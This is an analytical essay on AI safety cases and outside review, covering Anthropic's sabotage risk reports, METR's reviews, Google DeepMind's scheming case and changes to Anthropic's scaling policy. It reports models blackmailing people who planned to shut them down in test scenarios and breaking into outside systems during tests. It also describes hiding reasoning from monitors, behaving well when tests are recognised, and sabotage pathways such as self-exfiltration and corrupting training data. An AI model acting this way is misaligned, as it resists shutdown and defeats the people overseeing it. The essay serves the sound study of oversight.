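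Starting inside the company could also delay outside scrutiny. A government that sees developers writing safety cases may decide to leave safety to them for now. Meanwhile, only company employees learn to review the cases. Buhl and colleagues recognised a related danger even where a regulator does read safety cases. Officials who don't have to specify good safety practices themselves may rely on industry for information and develop less expertise. That danger would presumably be greater if they never saw the cases.

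By the time a government wanted to review safety cases, companies might have settled on a format, a set of familiar arguments and a standard of evidence that suited them. On this view, Anthropic's hope that other companies would adopt its approach is less attractive, because they could copy its weaknesses too. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators start by setting the acceptable level of risk. Developers would then have to present technical and operational evidence that they were below it. They would still write their own safety cases, but they couldn't change the limit if a case failed.

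Supporters of internal use can reply that companies were already releasing models in 2024, and would have kept doing so without any explicit argument for safety if they had waited for a regulator to ask for one. Even if the argument is imperfect, a colleague, a journalist or a later regulator can point out its errors. A safety case also leaves a record, which Buhl and colleagues suggested a regulator could use after the fact to assess whether a developer had been negligent in releasing a model. Executives who expected this would have a reason to take the argument seriously, although they might also decide to write less down.

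That is a good answer to anyone who wanted companies to wait, but a less convincing defence of keeping safety cases inside the company, because companies could have started at once and still shown them to a government. If a regulator received the cases only to stay informed, as Buhl and colleagues suggested, officials would gain experience, and the government could add enforcement powers later if future models proved dangerous enough.

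### Outside reviewers by late 2026

In 2024, arguably no outside body was ready to review safety cases, but state laws have since begun to change that. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, the trade publication The Paypers reported that November. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but those audits don't begin until 2028.

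Published frameworks describe a company's general policy, and companies write incident reports only after something has gone wrong. Neither gives outsiders the argument for releasing a particular model. The Illinois audits will at least give independent reviewers access to the process every year.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external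 auditor*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. The companies will also choose the auditors themselves, and none of the published deadlines requires an auditor to read a safety case or approve a release. These auditors would have far less authority and independence than ONR. But once a company has hired one, it can no longer justify keeping its safety cases internal by saying that there is nobody outside to read them. The company's expertise would still be a reason for it to write the case, and the auditor could review the case before the executives decide.

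## Whether a company can test its own argument

Outside review would matter less if people who write safety cases reliably found the weak points themselves. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

Joshua Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He said so to a writer on an AI safety forum who had emailed specialists to ask whether safety cases were worth the effort. As an example, he described a problem he said he wouldn't be thinking about if he hadn't been considering how to make a comprehensive safety case. A flaw could be too rare to show up in testing but common enough to appear once a model is in wide use. One copy of the model might come across an argument that turns it against people, then repeat the argument to all the other copies. Clymer thought it would be very hard to rule this out by testing the model or examining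 its internals, and concluded that developers would have to use a mix of AI models with different weaknesses.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects the opposite effect. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will damage their judgement, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence about the risk. He also worries about tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but change nobody's plans if it failed.

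The forum writer found no consensus in a handful of replies and published remarks, and Clymer relies on his own experience. The two may also have different situations in mind. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safety case for a hypothetical system loses nothing, but a company's employees might delay a launch by finding one.

### The record in engineering

The best-known failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The safety case, which the manufacturer had drawn up in the years before the crash, should have exposed that danger.

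Haddon-Cave found that the people working on the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The manufacturer left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. The project had a writer, a reviewer and a customer who made the decision, as the AI proposals recommend, but none of them seriously tried to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

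The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe. She also found that most writing about safety cases offered opinions or instructions, with little data on whether safety cases prevented accidents.

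Buhl and colleagues conceded much the same about the data 13 years later. The Nimrod inquiry doesn't provide the missing evidence, because one bad safety case reveals little about how many accidents good ones have prevented. Disasters are also so rare in these industries that comparing firms with and without safety cases could take decades.

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers can't rely even on this uncertain record. The 2024 proposals recommended safety cases partly because nuclear power and aviation use them, but that is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods for writing them. Engineers there normally start by listing the hazards, then estimate and reduce the risk from each and decide how much risk is acceptable. The safety case explains and justifies that work. Most published safety case sketches for AI start from a finished model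 instead.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize Goemans and colleagues' cyber template because it supports the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence is enough. Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute suggested writing a separate safety case for a stage such as pretraining, but Feakins and colleagues object that choices at one stage affect the others. They also think a company's safety culture matters more as its models become more capable, and read Hilton and colleagues as implying that it matters less.

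Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms a decision. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they consider many of the tests rigorous. They think Greenblatt's complaint applies to badly made safety cases, since a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint only partly, because the Nimrod's engineers worked in an industry that already had these methods and produced paper safety anyway.

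### Anthropic's trial on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published its practice attempt at an affirmative case about misaligned goals, which it called a risk report. Samuel Bowman, who led the work, described it in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) as the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for this kind of risk.

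Anthropic (2025) considered only sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument excludes catastrophes that people cause by misusing a model. It mainly concerns Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. Anthropic concluded that the argument also applied to Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which it released before finishing the report. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognising tests.

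The report runs to about 60 pages and took about six months. Bowman says his team spent most of the last several months gathering information by talking to hundreds of people. For each strange thing the model might do, they asked who would notice, whom that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This is closer than most of the earlier sketches to the practice that Feakins and colleagues recommend, because it covers the organisation around the model. But Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, so the work came too late to affect that model's training or launch.

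Bowman's team had planned to argue separately that the model would not be capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not be disposed to, and that Anthropic would catch any attempt. Any one of these arguments would be enough, which made the plan attractive. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%.

None of the three arguments was strong enough on its own. Bowman said that with no monitoring, current models can "do a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly sure that they had no hidden hostile aims, but couldn't rule out that an unusual situation would occasionally make one depart from its normal behaviour. Neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the monitoring it would need for the third argument.

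The final report therefore combines dozens of smaller claims under three main ones. It claims that Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, that the model can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

For the second claim, Anthropic's staff gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and asked it to complete both without a monitor noticing. When the model could reason in writing before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. The staff weren't confident that this was its best performance. For the third claim, they used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. In extreme invented scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down. Anthropic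 took some comfort from how openly it did so.

These claims depend on one another. Anthropic trusts its behavioural tests partly because it thinks Opus 4 isn't capable enough to fake good behaviour throughout them. If the model were better at deception than the staff believed, they would also have less reason to trust its apparent good intentions. The risk would then be higher than it seems when the three arguments are treated as independent.

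### Nine pathways to harm

Anthropic then considered nine ways that sabotage could lead towards a catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It also rated how much reassurance the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and monitoring each provided.

| Pathway | Frequency and difficulty of the actions | Reassurance from lack of bad intentions | Reassurance from monitoring |
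|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, again and again | High, low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models to use | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Low, low | Moderate | Weak |
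| Copying its own weights and running elsewhere | Low, high | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate, high | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing the information that reaches government leaders | High, moderate | Strong | Moderate |

The two estimates in the second column determine how much the general claims help. A model that had to misbehave thousands of times would need a lasting motive, and Anthropic had looked for one without finding it. A model that had to carry out a long, difficult plan would probably make a visible mistake. A single easy action requires neither a lasting motive nor much skill, so the general claims offer the least protection against it.

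Leaks are the clearest example. Opus 4 could post internal documents on the open internet in a few steps, and most technical employees had enough access that a model working on their behalf could collect a good deal of sensitive material. Anthropic tested for this by running 11 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, the model came across apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It never leaked anything. That result is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 2.7% in such situations (0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), even assuming the 110 runs were independent, which they weren't. Anthropic acknowledged that leaks were the hardest pathway to rule out, but also considered them the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

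Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4's sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It gave no number, explaining that its staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on one.

Bowman and colleagues said the drafting and the reviews had led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. They had also supported changes to Anthropic's training meant to make a model's written reasoning a more reliable guide to what it is doing. Bowman gave a smaller example of a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter to the argument about two or three of the pathways.

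The work also produced a list of improvements, with rough estimates of how much they would reduce the risk. Anthropic thought that automatically monitoring most internal use, with the power to interrupt the model, could reduce it more than tenfold. Adding simple monitoring tools to experimental agents could reduce it by up to half. These examples support Clymer's view that writing a case improves people's thinking. But they don't show that the writers found everything important, and one of the most serious errors was found only when outsiders asked about it.

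### The internal review and METR's review

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report first. The team's leader said in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, that an update to the Responsible Scaling Policy had included a mandate for internal review. Bowman said the team had access to all the information the writers had, checked the facts and analysed many of the results itself. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

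METR carried out the external review. According to Bowman, it had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't reached the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. METR could also ask Anthropic's staff questions.

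METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one. One was that the company hadn't penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company blamed internal miscommunication, which it said had become clear only because of METR's questions.

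The mistake mattered because Anthropic had taken the lack of sinister reasoning as evidence that the model had no sinister aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test would detect bad aims nine times out of ten and would never flag a harmless model. A clean result would then cut the odds of bad aims to a tenth of their previous level. If training had taught the model to leave such aims out of its reasoning, so that the test detected them only one time in ten, the same result would cut the odds only to nine-tenths. Anthropic revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from this kind of training pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

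METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had three significant doubts about the final version. First, it thought Opus 4 could have learned to avoid mentioning bad aims without reasoning about it. Anthropic's claim about complex tasks wouldn't rule that out, because keeping quiet may be a simple task. Second, and for the same reason, METR thought the model might recognise tests and behave well in them more often than Anthropic allowed for. Third, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions involved in two of the pathways, sabotaging experiments and corrupting training data. These actions could be easy if the company took few precautions.

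METR also raised smaller objections. Anthropic had been reassured by two exercises in which its methods caught models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR replied that the planted behaviour was broad and easy to trigger, so the exercises provided little evidence about rarer or subtler problems. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of these, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, a few of them new.

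METR had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. It also acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

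Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication. METR said this was to protect confidential information and that Anthropic made no changes.

### Two more reviews in 2026

METR was more critical of Anthropic's next report, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This report considered eight pathways and no longer treated leaks as a separate one. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might behave well because it recognised the tests. People had also seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in minor ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there might be other undiscovered problems.

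Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks METR's agreement with that claim as "Uncertain". METR accepted the report's overall conclusion partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but the executives who approved the release in February couldn't have had it.

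Access eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR withdrew or softened some objections as a result. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its test of whether the model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, and said the published score probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

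In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) rejected this argument in May, finding that the evidence didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of employees who used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate the work completely.

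METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. So the conclusion was probably right, but the argument was not a sound basis for it. An executive who checked only whether reviewers agreed with the conclusion would have missed the flaw in the argument.

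The miscounted answer favoured Anthropic's conclusion, and any careful colleague might have caught it. One such error is weak evidence of confirmation bias, since an honest mistake could also have gone that way.

### Google DeepMind's case and the missing premise

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers examined it, each working about one day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

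The safety case relies on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as whether people are monitoring it. Google DeepMind argued as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to tests.
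3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

An advantage of this structure is that its conclusion still holds if the tests are wrong about only one of the two abilities. But all the tests concern the second step, so if the first step is false, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind supported the first step by comparing the model with its employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same level of skill to do either. The company cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with no worked examples or case studies.

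They chose two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In both cases an ordinary change went through a powerful system and the usual checks failed to stop it, without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

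CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital. Google DeepMind hadn't said how much harm counted as severe, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses of more than $1 billion from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount.

A defender of the safety case could also reply that both events were accidents. The engineers had no hostile plan for a colleague to discover, whereas a scheming model might reveal its plan in its written reasoning before it acted. The examples therefore leave open whether a clumsy schemer would succeed, but they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause severe harm before anyone can reverse it. Google DeepMind needed to explain why a model couldn't exploit that. Anthropic had similarly found that its general claims about its model gave less reassurance against one-off actions.

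The reviewers found other gaps. The safety case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It didn't specify whether the system included tools and long-term memory. It also left out what would make the argument no longer valid, even though Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked, because those abilities also make products more useful.

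They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. One reason was that Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The company listed several weaknesses in its own argument and still expected it to hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the risk from those weaknesses or explain why that risk was acceptable.

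The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Some of their criticisms would be unfair to a research paper, but the objection to the first step would apply in either case.

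### What outsiders add

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviews uncovered different kinds of error. METR learned about the training pressure because it could question the company and ask for evidence behind the answers. No outsider could have learned about it from the published report. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had almost no inside information, but they could see without it that an important premise lacked support. They needed experience of other industries and a willingness to assume, following Leveson, that the system was unsafe.

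Limited access wasted some of the reviewers' time. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had done a full hazard analysis and kept it private, so they themselves worked out many of the possible routes to harm. With closer contact, they said, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents. Even so, the review took four person-months, which is modest compared with the six months that Anthropic's team spent on its first report. Such a review may still be too slow for a company that wants to release a model within weeks.

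Anthropic's internal reviewers had at least as much access as METR, but the mistake about training was discovered only through METR's questions. This suggests that access alone isn't enough to find such mistakes. Colleagues may share a mistaken belief about how their company works and see no reason to check it, while an outsider has to ask. One pilot isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and the internal team may have caught other errors before METR saw the drafts.

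Outside reviewers also need enough independence to publish unwelcome findings. In a later pilot with several companies, participants gave up the right to approve METR's industry-wide report before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement, but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

METR accepted the conclusion in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, even when it rejected the argument for it. These reviews therefore don't show how Anthropic would respond to an outsider who thought a model was too dangerous to use.

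## Whether the safety case governs the release decision

However, Anthropic has had to act when one of its own arguments failed. When it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its staff couldn't show that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold, but they hadn't established that it was above it either. The October 2024 procedure required Anthropic to treat the model as if it were above the threshold, so it released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before.

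### The release of Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the stronger safeguards, but Anthropic had already begun building them because it thought a model in the near future might need them. To guard against misuse, Anthropic trained classifiers, AI models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. More powerful classifiers search for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

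Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 safeguards, and described both decisions in the same system card. The argument made a visible difference, since only the model in doubt got the heavier protection.

Anthropic put conditions on the release of Opus 4 because the argument was missing, but it didn't stop the release. It had the safeguards in place at launch, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed a finished model for months to build them.

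Anthropic also changed the standard it had to meet shortly before the release. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against any sophisticated insiders or anyone a state had compromised. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to judge its own security, and an outsider can't tell how far the approaching launch influenced it.

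Anthropic had dropped another promise in March. In 2023 it had said it would define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, but it decided that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, which a freelance journalist published when Opus 4 launched, says the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, though its web page listing past versions didn't highlight it.

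### The research threshold

Anthropic handled the argument about misaligned goals differently. It had determined that Opus 4 was below the AI research threshold, so its policy didn't yet require an affirmative case. Anthropic described the 2025 pilot as not "load-bearing", meaning that no decision under the policy depended on it, and finished the document five months after releasing the model.

The pilot was a risk report rather than a safety case in the strict sense, because it didn't argue that the risk was below a level set in advance. The policy asked for "acceptable" risk without saying how much that was, so Bowman and colleagues estimated the risk and described it in words. A report like this can inform a decision, and it has done its job if the estimate is accurate, even when the risk is moderate. If a safety case finds a moderate risk when the limit is low, it has failed, and somebody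 has to decide what to do about it.

By the time Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was struggling to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and it wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When it released Opus 4.6, it again decided that the model hadn't crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It published the promised report on 10 February 2026, after the model's system card.

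When Anthropic had doubts about weapons, it treated the argument as having failed. Here it also had doubts, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It then voluntarily published much the same report that crossing the threshold would have required. A finding that the model had crossed it would also have obliged Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The voluntary report came out after the launch and placed no condition on the release.

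Later analyses appeared at various points in a model's life. Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview with the model. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's assessments, summarises the update's conclusion as a very low risk, but higher than for earlier models.

| Model | What Anthropic concluded | When the risk analysis appeared |
|---|---|---|
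| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Below the research threshold | October 2025, five months after release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Below the threshold, though this was getting harder to show | 10 February 2026, after the system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Misalignment risk very low, but higher than before | 7 April 2026, with the model |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and an unreleased model | Misalignment risk low; research speeding up, but by less than a factor of two | August 2026, about two months after the release of Mythos 5 |
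| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Not thought to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain | In the system card of 9 November 2026 |

METR assessed some of these models before release. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR (2026) couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities this way, but thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. These assessments could have influenced a release, but METR called both preliminary and had no power to stop a release.

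### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the policy that had called for an affirmative case. Under the old policy, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk below acceptable levels. Its replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Most of the demanding standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

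Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The table compares the version in force when the company released Opus 4 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

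| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for going ahead | Safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Main documents | Capability and Safeguards Reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering several models |
| Argument about misaligned goals | Anthropic must make one for a model past the research threshold | Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make one |
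| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with approval from the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing |
| Outside review | Anthropic seeks feedback from experts | Anthropic must obtain a published review if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the research threshold |

The new policy is closer to the idea of a safety case than any earlier version in that it states, for each dangerous ability, what a developer should make "a strong argument" for. For example, a company that relies heavily on its AI systems should argue that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The first such argument could be simple and rest on what the models can't do. Later ones would need some mix of monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' dispositions. Once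 AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, the developer should also consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

Anthropic thinks third parties would ideally decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Clymer and colleagues described much the same arrangement in March 2024. Anthropic kept the safety argument as an ideal for the industry but removed it as a general condition on its own releases.

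The AI Safety Levels have also lost much of their role. Anthropic still uses them as labels for safeguards it already has, and it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. For future models, it found listing the required controls in advance too rigid.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. The executives send each Risk Report to the board and the Trust after approving it, whereas the 2024 policy required them to share a deployment decision before acting on it. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. For now, they will usually be commenting on a decision the executives have already made, though Anthropic hopes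 eventually to have the outside review finished before the board sees the report.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, therefore has more say than it had under the 2024 policy, though it still can't veto an ordinary release.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, another new document, contains goals that Anthropic sets and grades in public but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one, due by January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system for this, compared it with several months of bounty results, and declared the goal met on 6 October 2026. Such a deadline can get engineers to build something, but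 missing it wouldn't delay a model's release.

### The commitments about competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

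Both promises depend on information that companies keep secret. Anthropic would have to know how close its rivals are, or how good their safeguards are, and it concedes that it often won't know enough. The most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections, in which case neither promise would require a delay. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases, and clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

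The competitive argument is also awkward because every developer can make it. If each company expects the others to continue, each has a reason to continue, even if it would prefer that everyone stop. Anthropic's conditional promises are meant to avoid this, but they work only if competitors show one another convincing evidence of their safeguards. Few competitors currently publish anything as detailed as Anthropic's reports.

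*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by somebody involved with the policy, anticipates that people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is true, and the 2024 footnote about competitors is one such warning. But the new wording gives outsiders less to check. Under the old wording, the company would have had to change a published rule before releasing a model without the required argument, and outsiders could have seen the change.

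In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of the October 2024 proposal's authors worked, welcomes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap as gains in transparency, though they rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. The institute would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

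### The August 2026 report

Much of the safety case survives in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment divides the argument into eight claims, with evidence beneath each. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If that kind of misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which loosely resembles the use of an AI adviser in Clymer and colleagues' deference arguments.

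Two of the ratings had worsened since Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

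The second change concerned weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had relied on these classifiers to release Opus 4 and later models, so one premise of the February assessment was partly false when the executives approved it. Anthropic therefore downgraded its February verdict. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that neither rating rose above "low".

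Anthropic reviewed an earlier judgement, found it too favourable and said so publicly, which is what regular reporting should achieve. But the new ratings had no automatic consequence, and Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. That may have been the right decision for a low risk. Without a stated limit, though, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how high the rating would have to go before the company had to act differently.

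In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists several more failures that Anthropic disclosed. They include an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. METR found a problem of the second kind in 2025, and Anthropic said then that it had moved away from it. Those who proposed safety cases in 2024 hoped that writing down the safety argument would lead developers to close such gaps, but this training problem has persisted.

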